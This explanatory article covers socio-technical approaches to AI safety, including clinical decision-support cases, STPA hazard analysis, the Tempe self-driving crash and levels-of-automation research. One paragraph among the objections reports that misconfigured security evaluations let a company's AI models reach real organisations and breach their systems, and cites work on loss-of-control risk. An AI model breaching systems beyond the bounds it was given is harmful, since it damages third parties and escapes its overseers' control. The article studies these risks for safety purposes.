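# Socio-technical approaches to AI safety: human factors, AI literacy and system design

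## What the socio-technical view of AI safety is

Socio-technical approaches to AI safety treat an AI system as one part of a larger system that includes its users, their tasks and the organisation they work in. The approach comes from studies of industrial work in the 1940s and 1950s. It borrows much from human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines and work to suit people. In practice, it broadens the choice of where to intervene. A hospital that wants fewer harmful errors from AI can look for a better model, but it can also train its staff, redesign the interface, change how the AI's output is checked, or give the AI less of the task.

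### An example from primary care

Between July and September 2024, clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi could press a button in the electronic patient record to get advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes one consultation in which a clinician followed harmful advice and wrote an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. Follow-up reviews found no adverse patient outcomes from harmful advice of this kind. Physicians identified such cases afterwards from the records, and the researchers caution that a record cannot show what a clinician had in mind before pressing the button.

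Suppose the physicians read this one correctly. The clinic network, Penda Health, and its supplier could have prevented the prescription at four points.

Nobody had trained the off-the-shelf model further on Kenyan patient data or supplied it with Kenya's treatment guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues think adapting it in these ways would more likely than not have improved its performance. The interface showed the model's advice as several paragraphs in a text box. A different interface might have checked each recommended drug against the clinic's list of approved medicines and flagged any mismatch.

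Another factor was the user's knowledge. Most of the clinics' staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being physicians. All clinicians had gone through an orientation that warned them the tool could produce errors, but the warning was general. A clinician who knew in which kinds of case the antibiotic advice tended to be poor would have had a reason to question it in this case. Finally, the workflow gave the clinician who asked for the advice full authority to decide what to do with it. The researchers mention other arrangements that future studies might try, such as showing the advice only to supervising physicians or offering it only for certain conditions.

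### The central claim, and the view it opposes

The central claim of the socio-technical view is that the safety of an AI system results from the model, the people who use it, the interface between them and the organisation around both, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. For example, in another consultation at the same Kenyan clinics, the same model again gave a potentially unsafe recommendation through the same interface, but the clinician overrode it and reached the correct diagnosis and referral.

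In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. They hold that the AI community so commonly assumes the opposite, that a developer can make a model safe everywhere by training and testing it, that people hardly ever state the assumption. For example, a phishing email lures its reader to a malicious web page, but the email itself is ordinary, and the model that drafts it never sees the page. A developer who wanted a model that could not write phishing emails would have to stop it writing emails altogether. They say the assumption persists because it suits everyone. If safety were a model property, companies could certify a model before release, and liability would depend on whether the model was as safe as certified.

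Their essay is about misuse, however. They expressly exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, and add that studying models makes sense for such harms. So the argument from phishing does not apply unchanged to the Nairobi prescription, where nobody meant any harm, but it still supports the narrower point that the consequences of an output depend on who reads it and what happens next.

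Researchers disagree about how much room this view leaves for work on the model itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes better models, extra benchmarks, fine-tuning and model-focused audits as attempts to solve a technology problem with more technology. It argues that safety requires continual management and repair across the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket statements in either direction. It argues that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that choosing the right level takes judgement.

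The reply is the stronger argument. A model that never produced the bad antibiotic advice would have protected every clinician in the network, regardless of training or fatigue. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing and aligning models is not useless. The socio-technical claim is compatible with this, because it denies only that evaluating the model is enough to establish safety. But it no longer works as an argument against spending money on models.

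### Where the idea comes from

The term "socio-technical" goes back to studies of coal mining by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a British research and consulting body founded after the Second World War. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published the studies in 1951. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes how new large-scale machinery should have raised each miner's output considerably, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked their own short tunnel and were paid by the weight of coal they brought out, which gave them quick feedback, pride in their work and competition with other teams. The new machines needed many men at once, so the teams dissolved, management measured output in aggregate, and the skills specific to each role were no longer useful.

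The researchers concluded that neither the machinery nor the men alone explained the trouble, and that the mine had to treat the two as a unit. Later theorists called this principle joint optimisation. Xu and Gao (2024) explain in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* that an organisation has a social subsystem (people, roles, culture, goals) and a technical one (tools, infrastructure, processes), and that improving one while ignoring the other lowers the performance of the whole. The Tavistock studies dealt more with output and morale than with accidents, so they provide the structure of the safety argument but little of its evidence.

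Human factors research dealt more directly with safety. It grew quickly during and after the same war, much of it around military aircraft. Psychologists examined mishaps that investigators had blamed on pilot error and found that many involved controls a pilot could easily confuse. The remedy in such cases was to change the cockpit. Because of this work, the field still distrusts "human error" as a final explanation, and the hazard analysis methods that safety engineers use today reflect a similar distrust.

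Researchers have since adapted both traditions to AI. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) builds on an account in which sociotechnical systems consist of technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules that range from statutes to habits and operating instructions. Its example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether the outcome is fair depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

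The older theory fits AI poorly in one respect. Xu and Gao note that early socio-technical practice designed the social side around fixed technology and processes. A coal-cutting machine, for example, worked the same way every day. AI systems can adapt and produce output that nobody predicted. To account for this, Kudina and van de Poel report a proposal to add artificial agents, and the technical rules that govern how those agents interact, to the list of components.

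The term "sociotechnical" has also become popular faster than people have agreed on what it means. Chen and Metcalf find that some policy documents leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss whatever they consider too messy for engineers. Both want it to mean an empirical method that involves studying how the technology operates in its setting, and holding developers, deployers and regulators responsible for what happens there as well as for how the machine runs.

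### The basic terms

*Automation* means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. For example, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note automates the writing. A *language model* is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words, which lets it answer questions, summarise and draft. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, stress that this is statistical prediction, and that such a model can produce plausible statements, citations or data that are entirely false. The output is fluent whether or not it is correct, as *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* puts it, so a reader who takes good prose as a sign of good information can be misled.

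An *AI agent* carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model might draft a letter inviting a patient to a clinic, whereas an agent would find a free appointment, book it and send the letter. Moëll and Sand Aronsson consider medical agents promising but inherently risky, because their greater autonomy may give people fewer chances to intervene.

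Three parties recur throughout the subject. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, and the *user* operates it. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI developed the model, Penda Health deployed it and the clinician used it. The patient, who could be harmed by a mistake, was none of these. Sometimes there is no deployer. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that a health worker can open a language model in a browser and start at once, without procurement, technical integration or any formal decision by the employer. No organisation has then designed a workflow around the tool, so the user has only the developer's product and their own knowledge to rely on.

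*Trust* is a user's attitude towards a system they depend on under uncertainty. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) distinguishes it from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. *Reliance* is what the user does with the system's output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it.

People can rely on AI too much, accepting wrong output (*overreliance*), or too little, rejecting correct output (*under-reliance*). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relays a case of overreliance from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. An AI note-taker dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was left believing they had nerve damage. In a case of under-reliance in Kenya, some clinicians kept to a risky plan although an AI model had offered them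 helpful guidance.

A person can accept a system's wrong answer without having trusted the system too much, so reliance is not a direct measure of trust. An incident at a general practice in London shows why. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a man in his twenties with no history of diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary generated by Annie, a tool from Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain, probable coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes, and it placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

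The practice required a person to review each document. According to an NHS representative, the member of staff reviewing this one spotted the mistake and began a corrected version, but lost concentration and accidentally saved the original. As a result, the practice's records relied on output that the reviewer had rightly distrusted.

The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both may be right, but the two explanations lead to different remedies. If the reviewer was at fault, the practice can tell them to concentrate. If the fault lies in a process that lets a distracted person file a draft already known to be false, the practice can make the software discard the old version once someone starts correcting it, or ask for confirmation before an unedited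 summary enters the record. More scepticism would not have prevented the error, because the reviewer already knew the draft was wrong.

People can also trust a system without relying on it. A clinician may think well of a tool and still ignore it because the waiting room is full. Agweyu and colleagues attribute some of the ignored advice in Kenya to clinicians losing confidence after seeing recommendations that did not fit local conditions, but they expect that there were other causes. Changing what people think of a system may therefore not change what they do. This limits what can be achieved by calibrating trust, meaning matching it to what the system can do. It also means that automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, is only one route to overreliance.

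### Three levers

A clinic or an office can rarely change a language model itself, though it may choose a different one. It can more easily train its users, design the interface and workflow, and set the level of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does and how much a person does.

The case for training starts from the gap between how competent an AI system looks and how competent it is. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argues that technical safeguards alone cannot close this gap, and that organisations should treat education as a core design requirement, for staff as much as for customers. The aim is AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use, judge and question AI systems. One advantage of training is that people can apply it to different tools, including those their employer has not approved.

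The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, says designers should expect users to make errors, game the system and use it in unintended ways, and should ensure that it does no harm regardless. Designers usually do this with safe defaults and fail-safe modes. By this standard, a system that is safe only when trained people use it is not yet safe. The standard is very hard to meet for a language model that gives medical advice, since almost any advice can hurt someone if the wrong person follows it. The report lists how to define and measure safety where trust and autonomy are involved as an open question.

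The level of automation affects what a user can rely on the system for. Penda Health could have limited the model to pointing out gaps in the clinician's notes, which would have removed the antibiotic recommendation, or it could have let the software fill in the prescription for the clinician to approve. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes the assumption that every increase in automation reduces human control by a corresponding amount. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) sets out his proposal to treat automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can often aim for a high degree of both.

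Many writers recommend improving system design and AI literacy together. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares AI to the motor car. Seatbelts and airbags made crashes less deadly, but the paper claims that cars became truly safe only once society also insisted on trained drivers. This history is loose, and an analogy cannot show how much each measure contributed.

The effects of combined measures do not necessarily add up. Measures may reinforce each other, as when an interface marks doubtful passages and training has taught the user how to handle them. One may make another redundant. For example, if the software blocks every drug that is not on the approved list, a lesson on spotting unapproved drugs adds little. Measures may also work against each other. A course can teach clinicians to verify each recommendation while the appointment schedule leaves them no time to do it, and a system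 that handles all the routine cases deprives its users of the practice they need for difficult ones. An organisation with a limited budget needs to know which of these applies, and it can find out only by measuring what users do when the output is wrong, with each measure in place separately and then in combination.

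## Safety as a property of the whole system

The argument that nobody can establish safety by examining the model alone has three steps. The harm an output does depends on how people use it. The same model can therefore be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Tests of the model alone leave the setting out. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, presents a version of this argument that draws on safety engineering. Each step holds, though more narrowly than it first appears.

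### How far the argument holds

The harm from false information, for example, depends on how a model is used. Weidinger and colleagues explain that a test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether those errors mislead anyone depends on who reads the text and whether the application labels it as machine-made. Whether they damage public knowledge depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

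Some AI outputs cause harm regardless of how people interpret them. A realistic sexual image of someone, made without their consent, wrongs them even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* acknowledges the argument that developers can deal with inherently harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model, but favours a wider set of measures.

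AI agents are a different kind of exception. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when a model can use tools, its mistakes can change data or permissions, not just produce wrong text. There may be no user who reads the output and decides whether to believe it. The harm still depends on the setting, specifically on what the agent has permission to do, but training users does little to prevent it.

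Research at one hospital gives some support to the claim that the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Chen and Metcalf describe research on Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital that helps clinicians detect sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought about physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of using the program and interpreting its output. The program disrupted existing routines and was effective partly because staff worked out new ones. A hospital that installed the same software without that effort could expect worse results, but a study of one hospital cannot show how much worse.

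The setting can also change a model's role. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a Dutch system, still in development, that would warn doctors of likely sepsis in premature babies. The system only advises doctors as long as they are free to ignore it. If the hospital makes its use compulsory, the system constrains their decisions and in effect takes over part of the control, even though the model is unchanged.

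The claim that tests of the model omit the setting is only partly true. Testers can include some of the setting, for example by running long conversations or having software play the part of a user. Long conversations matter because, as Kasneci and Kasneci report, a system that passes tests of single questions may still fail over a longer exchange. But a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for testers to reproduce them all before release.

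Tests of the model can still rule out particular hazards. If a model cannot produce working instructions for a weapon, however skilfully testers ask, a careless user or a badly designed interface will not make it dangerous in that way. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases that use such "inability arguments". The Knight First Amendment Institute criticises them for treating the model's capability as the source of harm. That criticism goes too far when the aim is only to rule out a particular hazard, because showing that a model lacks an ability rules out one route to harm. But the argument cannot be used for a model that is useful because it has the ability in question, such as one that drafts prescriptions.

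### STAMP and STPA

In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to analyse the safety of a whole system. As Rismani and colleagues recount, engineers had previously analysed accidents as chains of events in which parts failed or people made errors. This approach worked poorly for software, because a program can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident.

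Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the people, technology and rules in a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the state of the system can make an action unsafe even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

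Leveson and John Thomas built a four-step hazard analysis method on this model, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It could be applied, for example, to a hospital where a language model reads each patient's record and drafts the discharge letter, including the list of medicines to take at home. A doctor checks and signs the letter, and the patient's family doctor then prescribes from it.

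The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Here, a patient could be harmed, private information could reach the wrong person, or clinicians could waste time. The analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss, such as a signed letter listing a medicine that the patient should no longer take. They concentrate on what the hospital can control, so they include the contents of the letter but not the family doctor's later decisions. They turn each hazard into a safety constraint that rules it out. In this case, no letter may leave the hospital with a medicines list that conflicts with the patient's drug chart.

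Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Managers decide how many patients a doctor discharges in a shift, and learn from incident reports how this is going. The IT team chooses the model and its instructions, and sees the error logs. The doctor edits and signs the drafts. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of what it is controlling. For example, the doctor may believe that the assistant reads the drug chart when it reads only the admission notes.

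In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. STPA distinguishes four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the doctor's task of checking and signing the draft.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not do it | The letter stays unsigned, and the family doctor keeps prescribing a medicine that the hospital has stopped |
| The doctor does it when it is unsafe | The doctor signs a letter that lists the stopped medicine |
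| The doctor does it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor signs before the pharmacist has corrected the drug chart |
| The doctor stops too soon or continues too long | The doctor stops checking halfway down the list |

Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action, and they call each explanation a causal scenario or loss scenario. The doctor might sign a letter that lists a stopped medicine because the assistant copied it from the admission notes and the screen did not show its source. The doctor might also be wrong about what the assistant reads, or have twelve patients to discharge before noon. Or the supplier might have updated the model and changed how it handles medicines marked "on hold". Rismani and colleagues add this last kind of scenario for AI, because traditional STPA dealt with systems whose capabilities were fixed, whereas an AI system's capabilities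 may change faster than the safeguards around it.

Each scenario suggests a more specific constraint. The software must take the list from the drug chart and mark any conflict with the notes. Managers must leave time for checking. The hospital must test every new version of the model on past cases before doctors use it. Training could correct the doctor's false belief, but the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the assistant's sources changed.

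The analysts then repeat the process, because a new safeguard can fail in its own ways. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example from aviation. If pilots cannot reliably check the distance between aircraft, designers may add an automatic warning system, but they must then analyse the structure again with that system included.

STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the hospital still has to decide what to fix first. The evidence for using it on AI is also limited. Rismani and colleagues tried it on the sepsis warning system, an automatic insulin pump and tools that generate images from text. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion. This shows that analysts can apply the method to quite different AI systems, but not that organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

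### The Tempe crash

One accident shows how the parts of a system can depend on one another. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

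The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path properly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

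With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action. When it sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds remained.

The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had spent much of the trip looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

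Uber had made the car more dependent on this driver. It had cut the crew from two people to one and switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was in control. Managers could review video of their drivers at work, but rarely did. The board gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers, both of which the board attributed to a weak safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

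Testing the software alone in simulation could have shown Uber that it handled a pedestrian in the middle of the road badly. Such a test could also have measured the one-second delay, but not how often the driver would be looking elsewhere. The delay was defensible if an alert person was covering that second, and very dangerous otherwise. Whether the driver would be alert depended on how Uber staffed and supervised the cars, and on how well people stay vigilant when a machine does nearly all the driving.

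After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept the manufacturer's emergency braking active and returned to two-person crews. These changes addressed different causes, and one accident is not enough to tell which would have prevented the most harm.

### Other frameworks

STPA helps an organisation find out how a system could cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often people make the mistakes it identifies. Weidinger and colleagues address measurement by dividing safety evaluation into three layers.

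*Capability evaluation* tests the AI system's outputs and its technical parts, including training data and filters. *Human interaction evaluation* examines what happens when people use the system, including whether they rely on it too much and whether it works equally well for different groups. *Systemic impact evaluation* examines effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Some of these effects appear only when many people use a system.

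For the discharge assistant, evaluators could measure how often a draft lists the wrong medicine (the first layer) and how often doctors notice the error (the second). They might also examine whether family doctors across a region have stopped reading letters that all sound alike (the third). They can work on all three layers at once.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available up to October 2023 and found that most tested capability and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. The survey describes the field as it was then, but researchers still use the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), for instance, presents them as a framework for evaluating the risks of generative AI.

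Xu and Gao focus more on design. Their intelligent sociotechnical systems framework applies joint optimisation at four levels: the individual person working with AI, the organisation, the wider group of connected organisations, and society. They argue that a good design at one level cannot guarantee safety at the next. For example, a hospital's letters may be accurate, but the family doctor's AI system may summarise them badly.

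Xu and Gao also propose nine design principles, which they say still need validation. Several of these give people leadership or final authority over AI, but a person with formal authority may lack the time or information to use it.

In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) makes the related but more practical suggestion that organisations can arrange work to compensate for the shortcomings of AI. For example, colleagues can help explain a system's behaviour where the system cannot explain itself.

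Chen and Metcalf (2024) start from public policy in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, published by the research institute Data & Society. They ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can solve, and what inequalities of power are involved. They recommend that policymakers evaluate AI in real use as well as auditing its technical performance, and end uses that have not been shown to work in practice. They would also prohibit AI in some areas, such as decisions about public benefits, however accurate it is.

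The question about power can reveal harm that an evaluation of the product would miss. To stop one of its language models producing toxic text, OpenAI needed examples that people had labelled. As Chen and Metcalf recount, a contractor in Kenya paid workers poorly to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Users of the finished product saw less of this material because the workers had read and labelled it, but a test of the model would measure only the reduction in toxic text.

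The newest of these frameworks, from Ahmed, Anni and Rony's *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), concerns how one problem leads to another. It divides work with AI into four stages: task allocation, interaction, feedback and long-term adoption. It groups the risks into miscalibrated trust, cognitive burden, gaps in accountability, loss of capability, misaligned goals, and anxiety and stress about AI.

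Ahmed and colleagues describe how a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Detailed explanations are meant to help users judge AI advice, but they take effort to read, and a tired user may skip them and accept the advice. An interface that forces people to think for themselves may reduce overreliance but increase their workload and frustration. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of the links they propose remain largely untested, so the framework is better used to generate hypotheses than to choose remedies.

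| Framework | Main users | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Safety engineers, developers and deployers | Unsafe actions, their possible causes and constraints to prevent them |
| Three layers of evaluation (Weidinger and colleagues) | Evaluators | A plan for what to measure |
| Intelligent sociotechnical systems (Xu and Gao) | Designers | Principles for design at four levels |
| Three policy questions (Chen and Metcalf) | Policymakers | Conditions and limits on the use of AI |
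| Cascading failures (Ahmed and colleagues) | Researchers | Hypotheses about how risks affect one another |

STPA and the three layers work well together. A deployer could use STPA to identify that a doctor might sign a letter with the wrong medicine in it, then run an experiment with doctors to measure how often this happens and whether a new screen design makes it rarer.

### Objections

Some hazards come from what a model can do, whatever its users know. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, anyone with access to it gains some of that ability. Teaching people about AI does not reduce this danger, because it comes from users who understand the tool well and want to cause damage.

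*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It proposes requiring safeguards to always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do.

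The reply is sound, but it involves significant concessions. Matching safeguards to a model's capabilities requires measuring those capabilities first, so the constraint relies on the kind of model testing that proponents of the system view consider insufficient. And if no available safeguard is strong enough, the developer has to change, restrict or withhold the model, because redesigning a well-meaning user's workflow would accomplish nothing.

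Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 give some support to both positions. Anadolu Agency reported that misconfigured security evaluations had allowed the company's models to reach real organisations and breach their systems. The breaches required both models skilled enough to break into a network and evaluations that failed to keep them away from real organisations. The incidents also complicate the idea of testing a model in isolation, because people have to build that isolation and check that it works, which makes the test itself a system that can fail.

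Another objection is that the system view is too vague to test. If every accident results from interactions between people, technology and institutions, it is hard to imagine an accident that would count against the theory. For example, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the harm from Hurricane Katrina was produced by the hurricane, the levee failure, weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure together. This may well be true, but a government can't work out from a list of causes how many lives a stronger levee would have saved compared with better public services.

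The view is probably untestable in its most general form, but researchers can test more specific claims based on it. They can keep the model the same, change the interface or the users' training, and count how many wrong outputs users accept. If such changes made no difference across many experiments, the case for intervening outside the model would be much weaker.

The view may also spread responsibility so widely that nobody holds it. A developer can blame the deployer's workflow, and the deployer can blame the user or the model. Ahmed and colleagues expect this to get worse when several AI agents work together, because it is harder to trace which agent or person caused an error.

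Chen and Metcalf expect the opposite, because their version of the view keeps developers responsible after deployment. Rismani and colleagues give a more practical answer, which is to use STPA to connect each possible harm to the people who can prevent it. In the discharge example, the IT team would be responsible for testing new versions of the model, and managers for leaving doctors enough time to check. They could not later claim that checking was solely the doctor's job.

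A control diagram can establish in advance who has the power to prevent a harm, but holding them to account takes a contract, a regulator or a court. After the Tempe crash, for example, investigators documented Uber's failings in detail, but prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Responsibility fell on the nearest human, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

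## Levels of automation and how to choose between them

In Tempe, Uber assigned nearly all of the driving to its software and had one person watch it. Every deployer divides work between people and machines, and engineers have used numbered scales to describe such divisions since the 1970s. A shop that uses AI to handle refund requests could place its system on any of these scales, and each would describe a different aspect of it.

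### The scales

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table gives the levels in the form that later writers usually quote.

| Level | What the computer does | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A clerk reads the request, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists refund, part refund, replacement and refusal |
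| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the two that fit the shop's policy |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a full refund |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays once the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | It pays after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | It pays and notifies the clerk |
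| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | It pays, and the clerk can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | It pays, and reports only what it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | It pays and reports nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for safety, though it looks small. If the clerk is away from the desk, everybody gets a refund at level 6, rather than nobody as at level 5.

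Sheridan and Verplank's scale is mostly about who has the authority to decide. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a machine can also help with the work before and after a decision. They distinguished four functions, which designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The refund software might collect the order and delivery records by itself, estimate whether the claim is genuine, leave the decision to the clerk, and transfer the money automatically if the clerk approves.

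This model describes a system more fully, but it makes systems harder to rank. Suppose one program investigates every claim thoroughly and leaves the clerk to decide, while another investigates little but suggests an amount to pay. The first does more of the early work and the second more of the later work, so neither is clearly more automated.

The best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering body SAE International publishes for cars. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a human could.

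SAE wrote these levels for vehicles, but the idea of limiting automation to certain conditions applies to other systems too. The shop could let its software settle claims under £50 on domestic orders and pass all other claims to a clerk. If the software could not settle a claim and put it on hold until a clerk was free, it would resemble a Level 4 car. If it needed a clerk to step in within seconds, it would resemble a Level 3 car, and the shop would need a clerk who was always ready.

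An SAE level describes what engineers designed the system to do, which can differ from what the person in the car has to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still classified as Level 4 when a test driver is watching it, even though the driver must supervise it as closely as a Level 2 car.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

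| User's role | In the refund task | How the clerk can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The clerk runs the case and asks the agent for help with parts of it | Directs every step |
| 2. Collaborator | The clerk and the agent plan the case together and divide the work | Edits the agent's work or takes over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for the clerk's opinion | Pauses the agent or requests changes |
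| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission | Approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | The agent handles every case alone | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask for approval before each step, and a simple one can run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. The shop therefore has to decide both how often the agent must consult a clerk and whether it can move money at all.

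Other scales for agents use some of the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one in which "consultant" means that the AI gives advice when a person asks for it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person, whom the agent asks for advice. A contract that allows an agent to operate "at consultant level" could therefore be read in two very different ways.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help companies sort their own agents by risk, with stricter governance for more autonomous ones. This is sensible as long as autonomy is only one of the factors. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval from its user may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

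### What happens when automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of how the degree of automation affects human performance, combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of one of the four functions or took on later ones. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

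While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it (an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation generally did worse (−0.34 across nine). More automation also tended to go with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29), which is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system they supervise. The evidence for these last two effects was weaker, and the results of individual experiments often conflicted.

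Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. It was strongest in six experiments comparing software that helped people analyse information with software that helped them choose an action. Tau in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although only two of the six appear to have measured the latter. The 2014 analysis concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. It found no support for a simple rule that a medium level of automation is best.

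These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, so the shop cannot use them to estimate how many more mistakes its clerks would make. In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students, and the breakdowns were complete, so they had to take back the whole task. A language model more often fails by producing a plausible wrong answer, which the user has to notice before they can correct it.

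The main challenge to the idea that more automation brings trade-offs came from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020). In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

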